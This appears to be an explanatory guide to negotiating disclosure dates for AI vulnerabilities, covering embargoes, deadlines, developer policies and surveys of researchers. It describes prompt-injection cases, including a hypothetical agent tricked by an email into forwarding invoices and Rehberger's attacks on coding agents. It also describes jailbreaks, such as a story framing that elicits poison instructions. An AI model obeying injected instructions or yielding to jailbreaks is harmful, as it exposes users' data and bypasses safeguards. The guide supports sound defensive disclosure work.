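# Negotiating Disclosure Dates and Extensions with Researchers Who Report AI Vulnerabilities

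## What coordinated disclosure is and who decides when a flaw is published

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to the people who can fix it, then publishing it at a time the two sides work out together. For an AI flaw, those people usually work for the developer, the company or project that makes the model or product (older texts say "vendor"). The researcher is the outside person or team who found the flaw, and need not be a professional. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) mentions a five-year-old in San Diego who got into his father's Xbox account by holding down the space bar.

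The guide from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, places coordinated disclosure between telling everyone everything at once and never telling anyone. Users deserve to know about flaws in the products they rely on, but details that come out before a defence exists mostly help attackers. So everyone who knows of a flaw has to keep asking what to do about it, who else needs to know, and when. Most quarrels over disclosure are about when the public needs to know.

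Many people still use an older name, "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC avoids it because each side defined "responsible" to suit itself. Developers thought it irresponsible to publish a flaw before a fix was out, and researchers thought it irresponsible to leave the flaw unfixed.

### One report, from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher notices that the desktop app of an AI assistant keeps users' login keys in a file that any other program on the computer can read. The researcher sends a private report to the developer's security address. Householder and colleagues say a useful report gives the affected version, the steps that reproduce the problem, what an attacker could gain, and any date that matters to the researcher, such as that of a conference talk. The developer then acknowledges the report, commonly within 24 to 48 hours. At this point the researcher knows only that the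 report arrived, because the developer has not yet confirmed anything about the flaw.

Next, the developer's staff try to reproduce the flaw, since a report can be wrong about whether the flaw exists or how serious it is. If they can't reproduce it, they should tell the researcher exactly what they tried. They may also decline the report, preferably giving their reasons and a chance to appeal.

Fixing a flaw takes longer than outsiders might expect. A report often describes only one of several ways to reach the faulty code, and programmers may have copied that code into other products. Engineers have to look for the other routes and copies, change the code and test the result. Meanwhile, the developer may offer a mitigation, a measure that reduces the harm without removing the cause. Here, it might make login keys expire within the hour so that a stolen key soon stops working.

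All this normally happens under an embargo, a period in which those who know of the flaw agree not to publish it. According to CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles*, an embargo should have an unambiguous end date and last from a few days to a few months. It is more likely to fail the longer it runs and the more people it includes.

Then the developer releases the corrected app. Users aren't protected until they install it, and the time between release and installation is called the patch gap. To shorten it, the developer publishes an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, who is affected and what they should do. Householder and colleagues observe that people often install an update only because they know of a flaw, so a fix released without mentioning the flaw (a silent fix) spreads more slowly. The advisory usually carries a CVE ID, a public identifier for that specific vulnerability.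 Either the developer or the researcher can request one, and having it early helps keep all the drafts referring to the same flaw.

The researcher's technical write-up usually comes last. It is a blog post, paper or talk that explains how the flaw works and how they found it. Researchers often aim to publish at nearly the same time as the developer. The order can change. If somebody leaks the flaw in the first week, for example, the developer may have to write the advisory before there is a fix.

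### Who can publish, and who can only ask

The researcher starts with more bargaining power because whoever has the information decides whom to share it with, as CERT/CC's *Negotiating Embargoes* explains. Under the proposed rules it belongs to, a researcher may even withhold the report until the developer accepts an embargo. A researcher who sends the report while a proposal is still open has accepted its terms. A developer's silence counts as refusal, and after a refusal the researcher may publish immediately. CERT/CC wrote the rule this way so that nobody gains by stalling.

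These are proposed norms and, like an ordinary embargo, have no legal force. CERT/CC defines an embargo as an informal agreement that any participant may decline or leave at any time. No one is obliged to publish when an embargo ends.

A contract can change who decides the date. A non-disclosure agreement is legally binding, and breaking one can bring civil or even criminal penalties. Many bug bounty programs, in which developers pay for reports, work similarly. A researcher who publishes early loses the reward and, in some programs, as CERT/CC points out, also the developer's promise not to pursue legal claims over the testing. Anyone who accepts bounty terms may therefore have given up the choice of date before finding anything. Householder and colleagues urge developers to avoid demanding non-disclosure agreements where they can, because many researchers will keep a flaw to themselves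 rather than sign.

Without a contract the developer can only ask, but it has some leverage. It usually controls the fix, and it alone knows how far along the fix is. It can publish first. It can also threaten to sue, which may delay one publication but lose the developer the next private report. In a survey by a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cited by Householder and colleagues, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a developer.

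Both sides have reason to protect their reputations, since they are likely to deal with each other again. A researcher who abandons an embargo may be left out of the next one, and a developer with a bad reputation may learn of its flaws only when the public does. CERT/CC holds that a researcher's implied obligation to wait ends once the developer explicitly declines to act on the report.

Either side can bring in a coordinator, a neutral body such as CERT/CC or a national cyber agency that mediates between them. This is most useful when the researcher is inexperienced, the two sides are in dispute, or the flaw affects many developers at once. If CERT/CC accepts a case, it tries to reach the developer, helps to develop and test fixes where necessary, and plans to publish its own note, typically 45 days after the first attempt at contact. A developer who welcomes a coordinator as a buffer may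 therefore still have to work to the coordinator's publication date.

### What each side wants, and what they can trade

I Am the Cavalry, a group of security volunteers, sorts researchers' motives into protecting people, solving puzzles, prestige, profit and politics, in a list that Householder and colleagues reproduce. Money matters less often than developers tend to assume. In the survey above, only 15% of researchers expected a bounty in return for their disclosure. That figure is about a decade old, and some researchers may want payment without expecting it, but it suggests that a developer with no budget still has something to offer, such as credit or a disclosure date that fits the conference calendar. The two big hacker conferences, Black Hat and DEF CON, are in early August, and CERT/CC often sees reports rise a few months before events like these.

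Developers want time above all, and they also want to look competent. They want time partly because a rushed fix can create new problems. Their worry about reputation is less well founded. Some fear a long public list of flaws in their products, but a short list may only mean that a developer has frightened researchers away. Householder and colleagues think a consistent, timely response is better evidence of quality than the number of flaws listed. Users want protection and enough information to protect themselves, but they take no part in the negotiation, and developers and researchers both claim to speak for them.

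The date gets most of the attention, but the two sides can bargain over at least four other things:

- **Detail.** The researcher can publish everything, including working demonstration code, or only enough for users to protect themselves.
- **Order.** The advisory and the write-up can appear together, or the advisory can go first.
- **Wording.** Householder and colleagues recommend that both sides see the draft advisory, so that each can correct errors and neither gets a surprise.
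- **Credit.** The same draft lets the researcher check that the right person or team gets the credit.

These options let the parties compromise when they cannot agree on a date. A researcher with a fixed conference slot might give the talk and hold back the demonstration code for a few weeks. Partial publication still carries a risk. In CERT/CC's experience, a skilled person who hears only that some feature has a flaw can often find it, so a vague teaser can be worse than either silence or a proper warning.

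### Three kinds of AI vulnerability

Disclosure customs developed around conventional software. Householder and colleagues define a vulnerability as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a security policy. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prefer the broader word "flaw" for AI systems, and extend it to violations of safety policy and other undesirable effects. Flaws in this sense include three quite different kinds of problem, and the stages above suit some better than others.

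The readable login keys are an example of **an ordinary software flaw in an AI product**. The fault is in conventional code, so a programmer can find it, correct it and test the correction.

**A prompt injection flaw in an agent.** Prompt injection is text, placed in material an AI system reads, that makes the system follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent, an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions, to summarize the morning's email. One message tells the agent to forward all recent invoices to a stranger, and the agent forwards them. There may be no single faulty line of code to correct. The developer can make the agent ask permission before it sends anything, which limits the damage but leaves the agent susceptible to injected instructions. The researcher and the developer may then disagree about whether the flaw has been fixed.

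The usual example of **a flaw in the model's behavior** is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A model that refuses a plain request for instructions on making a poison might supply them when the user presents the request as part of an elaborate story. The user has not broken into any system and is not the victim. The same wording may also work on several developers' models. Longpre and colleagues note that the researcher has to notify each developer separately, because recipients do not share reports by default.

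Developers treat the three differently. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that Google divides prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three of them in its vulnerability program and sends content violations elsewhere. OpenAI's form for vulnerabilities, on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, had a route to public disclosure, but they found no such route on its separate form for safety incidents. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed or which one applied to their flaw. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion contributes to a habit of posting jailbreaks straight to social media.

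A developer that rules a jailbreak out of scope also weakens its case for asking the researcher to keep quiet about it. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes the details of a problem when the developer says it will not fix it. The team reasons that the developer has in effect called the problem an ordinary bug, which people may discuss freely. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI models, so a developer that wants an embargo on a jailbreak has to treat it as worth fixing.

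Much AI also differs from installed software in that it runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can make a change without users installing anything. This removes the patch gap, and with it the most practical reason for an advisory. Householder and colleagues observe that operators often fix problems in websites and cloud services in place, with no public disclosure afterwards. Users may still want to know whether a flaw exposed them, and other developers could learn from it, but the researcher may be the only party pressing for publication.

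### How fixed deadlines came about

Before disclosure deadlines, people who found flaws mostly chose between the two extremes. Supporters of full disclosure published everything, sometimes without warning the developer, because they believed customers could then defend themselves and demand a fix. Others kept flaws secret until the developer was ready, even though that could mean never publishing them. It is difficult to say how well secrecy worked, because the flaws it covered are hidden.

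In October 2000, Hernan (2000) announced on the security mailing list Bugtraq, in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, that CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. Active exploitation, an especially serious or trivial threat, or the need to change an established technical standard could bring the date forward or delay it, and CERT/CC would negotiate other schedules with developers when required. It would still not publish exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw, Government Technology reported. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day period.

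For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let developers choose the publication date. (Project Zero calls this arrangement "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", a narrower use of the term than CERT/CC's.) Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so Project Zero set a disclosure deadline of 90 days after the report, when it would publish the flaw whether or not the developer had fixed it. From February 2015, it allowed a 14-day grace period for developers who had committed to ship a fix before the grace period ended.

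By July 29, 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 vulnerabilities under the 90-day rule and published 95 of them without a fix available to users, so developers had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. This differs sharply from the earlier decade, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and software companies were also improving their security for other reasons. Project Zero also acknowledges that some developers put its reports ahead of other people's, so a lone researcher who announces the same 90-day deadline may not get fixes as quickly.

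If the developer believes the researcher, a deadline means that delay leads to publication instead of prolonging the secrecy, as it did when the developer chose the date. To postpone publication, the developer needs the researcher's consent to an extension, which is an agreed move to a later, named day. Practice varies on how readily to grant one. Householder and colleagues, who in 2017 put the normal range at 45 to 90 days, advised both sides to treat any such number as the start of a negotiation. Project Zero made exceptions in 10 of roughly 2,100 cases, and its current 90-day deadline will shorten to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028, according to Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*.

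## What a developer should promise before any report arrives

An inbound policy is a company's published rules for the reports it receives about its own products. Researchers can read it before they get in touch, so it sets the developer's opening terms. A request for silence can seem routine in a published policy but look like an attempt to bury the flaw if the developer first makes it in reply to a report.

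The most recent official advice on writing such a policy is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the US National Security Agency, Japan's JPCERT/CC and the national cyber security centres of the Netherlands and the UK. The guide creates no legal duty, but according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of covered digital products to have a coordinated disclosure policy from December 11, 2027.

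### How many AI companies have a policy

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, drawn from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's reporting rules on its website, on the big bug bounty platforms and through web searches. They found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address, for 96 companies (36%). Another 21 gave only a contact address or similar channel. About 16% had a fuller policy but paid nothing, and 40% ran a bounty program.

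People find flaws even when a developer has no channel for reporting them. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which orders US federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies, warns that people who can't find an authorized channel may turn to their own social networks instead. Others could then learn of the flaw before anyone who can fix it does.

Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among the companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI and only 8% had no reporting channel. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy, yet it has fixed a prompt injection flaw in its agent. A researcher deciding whether to report could not have known from the policy that the company would fix such a flaw.

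### Scope

The scope clause lists the systems and kinds of flaw that a program accepts reports about. CISA and its partners advise making the scope as wide as possible, because attackers ignore such limits. They still recommend prohibiting harmful acts, such as deleting data or knocking a service offline, and asking researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it.

For AI flaws, acceptance depends heavily on how a policy describes the problem. Piao and colleagues counted how often companies that mentioned a type of AI flaw accepted reports of it. When the policy described the flaw as a breach of ordinary security, such as access to another customer's data, companies accepted it in 91% of cases. They accepted prompt injection in 10 of 14 mentions, but jailbreaks in only 3 of 11, and hallucinations (false statements by the model) in 1 of 7. These counts are small and cover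 only companies that addressed the subject. Companies most often excluded a flaw because it had no demonstrable security impact or because the model was behaving as expected.

The largest developers mostly follow this pattern. Anthropic's bug bounty rules of May 2026 exclude jailbreaks and harmful content, and direct people who find them to a separate email address. OpenAI (2025) likewise excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from its policy on CVE IDs. Piao and colleagues quote Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks, which are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be infeasible. Google has a separate program for abuse risks. Microsoft publishes a table that rates the severity of common AI flaws, so researchers can estimate how seriously the company will take a report before they submit it.

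Scope is also changing. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as conventional security flaws. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if they work at least half the time. That threshold filters out flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous flaws, because an attacker who can send the same message to a thousand people doesn't need it to work on most of them. Jailbreaks remain outside the public program, although OpenAI occasionally invites researchers to private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk.

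A scope clause usually states what the developer will pay for. It should also state what the developer wants kept confidential. Anthropic, for example, asks researchers in its bounty rules to keep vulnerabilities confidential, but doesn't specify whether that applies to a jailbreak reported by email. Some researchers will have their own rules about what to keep confidential. Transluce, an AI evaluation group, says in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that it gives developers advance notice of flaws that could soon cause real harm and have a feasible fix, including universal jailbreaks. It puts most problems with a model's behavior in another category, and it reserves the freedom to publish research on system flaws.

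Companies that build on someone else's model need one more clause in their policy, because a flaw in their product may come from the underlying model, which they can't change. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either forward such reports to the model's developer or name the models they use and point researchers to the right policy.

### Acknowledgement, updates and time to fix

The promises about time are the easiest to compare, since each is either a number or the lack of one.

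| Promise | CISA and partners advise | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | Within a stated time, such as two to three business days | Within three business days | Aims for three business days |
| Send updates | Regularly, without waiting for the researcher to ask | "Best efforts" | When there is noteworthy news |
| Fix the flaw | Within a stated time frame | Promptly, as far as feasible | No stated time |
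| Allow publication | Within a stated time frame that both sides can adjust | After Anthropic confirms in writing | On a timeline agreed after a fix or sufficient mitigation |

Both companies meet the official advice on acknowledgement, which is the easiest of these promises to keep. The agencies also advise against sending reports through ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or accidentally disclose them.

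The promises about updates are much weaker. A researcher who has heard nothing for a month cannot tell whether the engineers are struggling with a difficult fix or have forgotten the report. The terms "best efforts" and "noteworthy" both let the developer decide how long a silence is too long. A developer could easily promise a message every two weeks, even if it only confirms that nothing has changed.

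A time to fix is harder to promise, particularly for prompt injection. The agencies say the time frame can be a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a default from which to negotiate. They want the developer to release a fix or guidance on mitigation within that time, even if this means departing from its normal release schedule. A developer that can't promise a complete fix could therefore promise a mitigation by a certain day.

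Many AI companies make no promise about timing. Piao and colleagues found a commitment on response or resolution times in 65% of the policies that mentioned AI, against 31% of those that did not. Counting the companies with no reporting channel, no more than about a quarter of the 264 had made any such commitment. The wording ranged from "within 90 days" to a promise to reply as soon as possible. The gap between the two groups probably reflects experience more than anything specific to AI, because policies that mentioned AI were more complete in almost every other respect too. The study measured only what companies promise, and they may answer faster or slower than their policies suggest.

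### When the researcher may publish

The developers' policies are least definite about publication. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. But in its bounty rules, it also asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw, to the public or any third party, until they have written confirmation from the company. Read literally, "any third party" includes a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which a researcher might turn to if the confirmation never came. The rules do allow researchers to report similar flaws to other companies.

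OpenAI asks researchers to keep the details private while it works on a fix. It will work out a disclosure timeline with them only when it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation. Its July 2024 bounty rules on Bugcrowd required confidentiality until the security team authorized release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report. The November 2025 policy has no such figure. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the latest changes to the bounty, which concern rewards, and mentions no new disclosure terms. A researcher should therefore check the live bounty rules before relying on the 90 days. Even in 2024, the figure was only a target, and researchers still needed OpenAI's permission to disclose after 90 days had passed.

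Neither company sets a date after which a researcher may publish without its consent. Both bounties also refer researchers to the general disclosure terms of their host platforms, HackerOne for Anthropic and Bugcrowd for OpenAI, and anyone submitting a report should read those too. Other companies are often even vaguer. Only about half of the policies that Piao and colleagues collected had any guidelines on disclosure.

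There is a reasonable case for leaving the date open. Nobody can know how long a fix will take until they have seen the flaw, and a deadline set in a policy years earlier may be badly wrong for a problem that requires retraining a model. If the date arrives before the fix, publication exposes users who have no defence. OpenAI is at least consistent about this. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced a policy that also leaves the timeline open by default for flaws OpenAI finds in other companies' software.

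The main objection to keeping a flaw confidential until it is fixed is that the developer decides when the secrecy ends, although it has the most to lose from publication. It can prolong the secrecy by doing nothing, as Project Zero found before it set deadlines. AI makes this worse because some flaws may never have a complete fix, and a developer can always argue that its mitigation isn't yet sufficient. Meanwhile, users stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw, which is why CISA and its partners warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk.

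Uncertainty about the fix is a good reason to let the date move, but not to have no date at all. A developer could promise that a researcher may publish a set number of days after reporting, unless both agree on another day. The developer could still ask for more time, and the researcher would know what happens if the developer stops replying. Anthropic already sets deadlines when it reports flaws to other developers. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives them 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest.

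### Legal protection

Testing someone else's system can break anti-hacking laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, if the owner has not authorized it. In a safe harbor clause, the developer authorizes testing by researchers who follow its policy and promises not to take legal action against them. CISA and its partners offer sample wording in which the developer also promises to make the authorization known if a third party sues a researcher over testing that complied with the policy. They suggest that lawyers adapt the text to local law.

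Piao and colleagues also found a promise of safe harbor in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others.

These details can give the publication rule legal weight. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, which includes the confidentiality request. A researcher who publishes after six months without an answer would therefore seem to lose that protection, even if the original testing was harmless. Anthropic might never sue, but a cautious researcher has to consider the possibility. A better clause would protect the testing regardless of any later dispute over dates.

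Anthropic protects only reports that are unconditional and free of threats, and OpenAI's 2024 rules had much the same condition. Both companies need some defence against extortion. But if a researcher writes, "I will publish in 90 days whether or not you have fixed this," many researchers would consider that an ordinary disclosure deadline, while a nervous lawyer might call it a threat. The developer can prevent the misunderstanding by stating in its policy that announcing a publication date is not a threat, but demanding money for silence is.

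### Credit

Credit is the simplest thing to promise. The agencies suggest that developers consider naming researchers in advisories if the researchers agree. OpenAI will credit researchers by name, alias or affiliation on request, and Anthropic will credit them with their permission.

This kind of credit only works if there is a public notice. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* offers credit in whatever public disclosure the company chooses to make, which may be none. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE IDs for flaws on its own servers, where much of an AI service runs. A researcher could report a serious flaw, see it fixed within days and get no public credit unless the developer permits a blog post about it. A public thanks page that lists researchers even when there is no advisory would fix this at almost no cost. It would also remove one reason for researchers to publish on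 their own.

### Non-disclosure agreements

The confidentiality requirements discussed so far come from published rules. A non-disclosure agreement puts confidentiality in a separate contract, with the legal consequences CERT/CC warns about. CISA and its partners advise against blanket restrictions of this kind, and tell developers to check that any outside bounty platform they hire doesn't impose them either.

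Anthropic nevertheless requires a nondisclosure agreement in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The program pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to break its rules across a wide range of requests. The company is interested in jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats. It gives participants free access to a version of the model for testing and a set of harmful questions that a successful jailbreak must get the model to answer. In return, they sign the agreement, which lets them mention the program and their part in it but requires Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak they find, even after the company has resolved the problem.

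Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. The question set is sensitive because it shows what kind of knowledge Anthropic thinks would help someone build a biological weapon. Participants may also test safeguards that the company has not yet released. And anyone who reads a working universal jailbreak can try it immediately, without developing it further.

The case for secrecy is weaker for jailbreaks that no longer work. Publishing one could still help attackers, who might adapt it or try it on another company's model. But the risk to another company's model is also a reason to warn that company, and the program's terms appear to forbid this without Anthropic's consent. Secrecy also prevents outside experts from checking whether the fix addressed the underlying weakness or just the one example.

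Nondisclosure agreements may deter the researchers a developer most wants. When OpenAI launched its bounty program in 2023 with a nondisclosure requirement, Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told Culafi of TechTarget that the best researchers refuse to sign away their right to speak for pay that isn't guaranteed. She added that the public should hear about problems a company chooses not to fix. This is one expert's judgment, but Householder and colleagues give developers much the same warning.

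A narrower agreement would keep most of the benefit. It could protect the question set and unreleased safeguards for as long as necessary, since the developer supplied them. Confidentiality for the researcher's own finding could have an end date, or at least a review date, and the agreement could allow confidential reports to other affected developers. The joint guide objects to *blanket* restrictions, so a limited contract for invited testers may be compatible with it, but an agreement that everyone must sign before reporting an ordinary flaw would not be.

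### What the reporting form should ask

Most researchers encounter a developer's policy through a reporting form, which often omits information they need to negotiate disclosure. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only three accepted anonymous reports, one of them Anthropic's. Nine offered some route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations. The forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's on Bugcrowd to 53 for ATLAS, a project of the US nonprofit MITRE. Longer forms provide the developer with more information, but tired volunteers are more likely to abandon them.

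Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations. Its form has six required fields and shows other questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. A researcher can send the same report to several developers and coordinators at once. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and the team used their comments to improve the form. The team has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

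Few reporting systems ask whether the researcher has already published the flaw or is about to, though this is the most useful question for a negotiation. People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they badly need this information, but of the 12 systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's asked for it. Anthropic's policy requests it, but a researcher who goes straight to the form may never see that request. An optional field for the planned publication date would let the developer learn on the first day about a conference talk that it might otherwise discover from the conference program.

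## Answering the report, and why slow or hostile answers lead to early publication

After reporting a vulnerability, a researcher learns more from the developer's replies than from its policy. The developer may send only four or five replies in the first two weeks, but they come just before it asks the researcher to stay silent about the vulnerability, which is a valuable concession.

### The first two weeks

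Suppose a report arrives on a Monday about the desktop app that kept login keys where any other program could read them. By Thursday, a person should have written back with a case number and the name of one contact. An automatic receipt is not enough, because it goes out even if nobody opens the report. The contact doesn't have to be the engineer who will fix the flaw, but must be able to find out what that engineer is doing, and needs a deputy for holidays. The usual failure at this step is silence, but it is also a failure when three employees ask the same question in turn, or when somebody directs the researcher to a form they have already filled in.

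The engineers then try to reproduce the flaw, ideally within the first week. If they can't and reply only "could not reproduce", the researcher can't tell how carefully they tested. This step is harder with AI models because the same prompt can produce different answers. It helps to give the researcher a count, such as two successes in fifty attempts, and to ask for the exact model, settings and time of the original conversation.

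By the end of the second week the researcher should have a verdict: whether the developer accepts the report, how serious it thinks the flaw is, and why. Google's status messages to people who report flaws, reproduced in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), are a good model. Google warns them that an assessment can take a couple of weeks. When it decides that a report doesn't need tracking as a security bug, it explains why and promises to keep reading and answering whatever the researcher adds. That promise is worth copying because first verdicts are sometimes wrong. Closing a report without giving reasons is a mistake. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) quotes a bug hunter (someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards) who had seen programs close valid reports as "not applicable" and then ignore any comment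 on the decision.

Some flaws take longer than two weeks to assess, and the developer can say so. Every message should end with the date of the next one, and the contact should keep to that date. A missed update is more damaging than it might seem, because the developer will soon be asking the researcher to trust its date for the fix.

Replies can strike the wrong tone at any of these steps, sometimes for understandable reasons. In *How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), 11 interviewees described the burden of low-quality reports, and some maintainers said they felt personally attacked when a report arrived. One remedy is to have someone other than the developer of the faulty code write the first reply.

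### What a researcher can infer from silence

A researcher can see almost none of the work inside a company. Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026), a well-equipped academic team, studied how makers of routers and cameras handled reported flaws in *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, but even they could observe only what went into each company's process and what came out. They had reason to distrust what came out. When they ran 54 known exploits against the software of 566 devices, they found 467 combinations of device and working exploit, and in 422 of them nobody had publicly listed the device as affected.

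The developer's messages are nearly all the evidence a researcher has that waiting protects anyone, so silence can quickly reduce the researcher's confidence. As a hypothetical example, suppose the researcher starts out 80% sure that the developer is working on the flaw. Suppose also that a developer who is working on it has a 70% chance of writing in any given week, and a neglectful one has a 10% chance. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the researcher's confidence falls to 57% after one silent week, 31% after two, and 13% after three, even if the engineers were working on the flaw the whole time.

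If nobody is working on the flaw, waiting leaves users unwarned and exposed to anyone else who finds it. The researcher then starts to see publication as the only way to get a fix, or at least to let users protect themselves. They may be wrong about the developer, but their reasoning is sound given what they have seen.

The same example explains why some updates work better than others. "We are still looking into it" takes no effort to send, so a neglectful developer might send it too, and it should do little to change the researcher's view. "We reproduced it on Windows but not on a Mac, and the next test build is due on the 14th" is much harder to write without having done the work.

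### When the developer says it isn't a vulnerability

Unlike silence, a rejection removes the developer's reason for asking for secrecy, which is why Project Zero publishes any problem that a developer declines to fix.

AI flaws often provoke these disputes, partly because people disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Piao and colleagues contrast two views. In the first, AI flaws are a special kind of vulnerability because they exploit rules a model learned from data rather than instructions a programmer wrote. In the second, only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model. A developer who holds the first view may send a data leak to the model safety team. To a researcher who holds the second, this looks like the company disowning an obvious security flaw.

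A developer can say that a report falls outside its bounty program but that publication would still put people at risk, for example because other companies' products share the weakness. It then has to explain the risk and propose a publication date, as it would for a flaw it had accepted. It can't reasonably expect the researcher to keep quiet if it simply rejects the report.

Hostile answers give researchers a reason to avoid dealing with the developer at all. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), AI developers have targeted researchers for their work and told some to redact parts of their findings. This may not lead to more publication. A frightened researcher may tell no one, which spares the developer an embarrassing blog post but leaves the flaw in place. Two of the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they sometimes don't report possible flaws because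 they expect an argument over scope.

### What researchers say in surveys, and what they did

The best-known numbers come from a 2016 survey of 414 researchers and 285 companies by the US government working group cited earlier. In NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 92% of the researchers said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, while 4% typically went straight to the public and 4% typically told nobody.

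More than a quarter of the researchers said they had published a flaw because a time frame for a response had passed, and a further 20% had seriously considered it but held back. Both figures are self-reported. The working group adds them together to say that nearly half had at some point considered going public. That is true, but the share who published is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often a missed date leads to publication. Even that figure counts people rather than reports, so it includes someone who published once in twenty years.

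Researchers in the survey also heard less from developers than they expected. Of those surveyed, 95% expected to hear when the developer had resolved the issue, and 58% did. About two-thirds expected regular updates in the meantime. Yet among those who expected a timeline for the fix, only 18% thought that developers should keep to it whatever the circumstances of the flaw. This suggests that most researchers would accept a delay if the developer explained why it needed more time. And 84% said they were available to answer questions, so an engineer who is stuck on a report can usually ask the researcher who sent it.

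These results have serious limits. The working group recruited respondents through social media, the press and personal contacts, and warned that people with an interest in disclosure were more likely to answer. Respondents could also choose more than one answer, so the shares who called their communication with developers mostly productive (about 60%) and mostly frustrating (about 54%) add up to more than 100%. The main weakness for the question here is that the working group asked only about missed time frames, so a developer who sent weekly updates but missed the date would count the same as one who never replied. The survey also predates today's AI products.

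Akgul and colleagues examined in more detail what annoys bug hunters, using participants recruited from 2019 onward. They first asked 56 hunters to list what made the work difficult. Thirty named poor responsiveness, the most common answer, and 26 named dissatisfaction with the response, the second most common. Next, 159 hunters rated how challenging each of 16 problems was, and the same two ranked highest. Finally, the team interviewed 24 hunters about their reasons.

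The team gave each problem a score, or worth. If one problem has worth *a* and another *b*, the chance that a hunter rates the first as the greater challenge is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Poor responsiveness scored 0.130 and restrictions on publishing scored 0.041, so the model gives a 76% chance that a hunter would find unresponsiveness the bigger problem. The chance is 82% when unresponsiveness is compared with legal threats, which scored 0.028. Fear of legal action looked much more important in the 2016 survey, but bounty programs often promise legal protection, so their participants may have less to fear.

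In the interviews, 16 of the 24 hunters recalled disagreeing with a developer's assessment, usually about whether the flaw counted, how severe it was, whether someone had already reported it, or whether they could publish. Nine also faulted other hunters, mostly for unclear reports. Four said they could tolerate late payments as long as they kept getting updates.

The study is good evidence that slow and unexplained answers damage the relationship, but only indirect evidence about when people publish. With a reward at stake, an angry bug hunter is more likely to complain or move to another program than to publish. One interviewee said that frustration made it more tempting to exploit the flaws, but did not describe doing so.

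### Silence and accusation: the Month of AI Bugs and Eurostar

In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, published 29 posts on flaws in AI agents, most of them coding tools from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic. Many of the attacks relied on prompt injection. Rehberger had first reported the flaws in the coding agents privately. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), many developers fixed the problems quickly, some within days, while others ignored the reports for months and a few stopped replying.

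Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarized the first 15 posts and found that in an "alarming number of cases" the developer had not fixed the flaw within the 90 or 120 days allowed. In several posts, the researcher explained that the reason for publishing anyway was to let users protect themselves and make informed decisions about the risk.

The developers may have had a better reason than neglect. Willison noticed that fixing most of the remaining flaws would have made the tools much less useful. An agent that can't open web pages or run commands without permission is safer, but many customers bought it to do those things. Rehberger thought that some of the companies didn't know how to handle prompt injection. Either explanation would have been worth sending, even if it was awkward.

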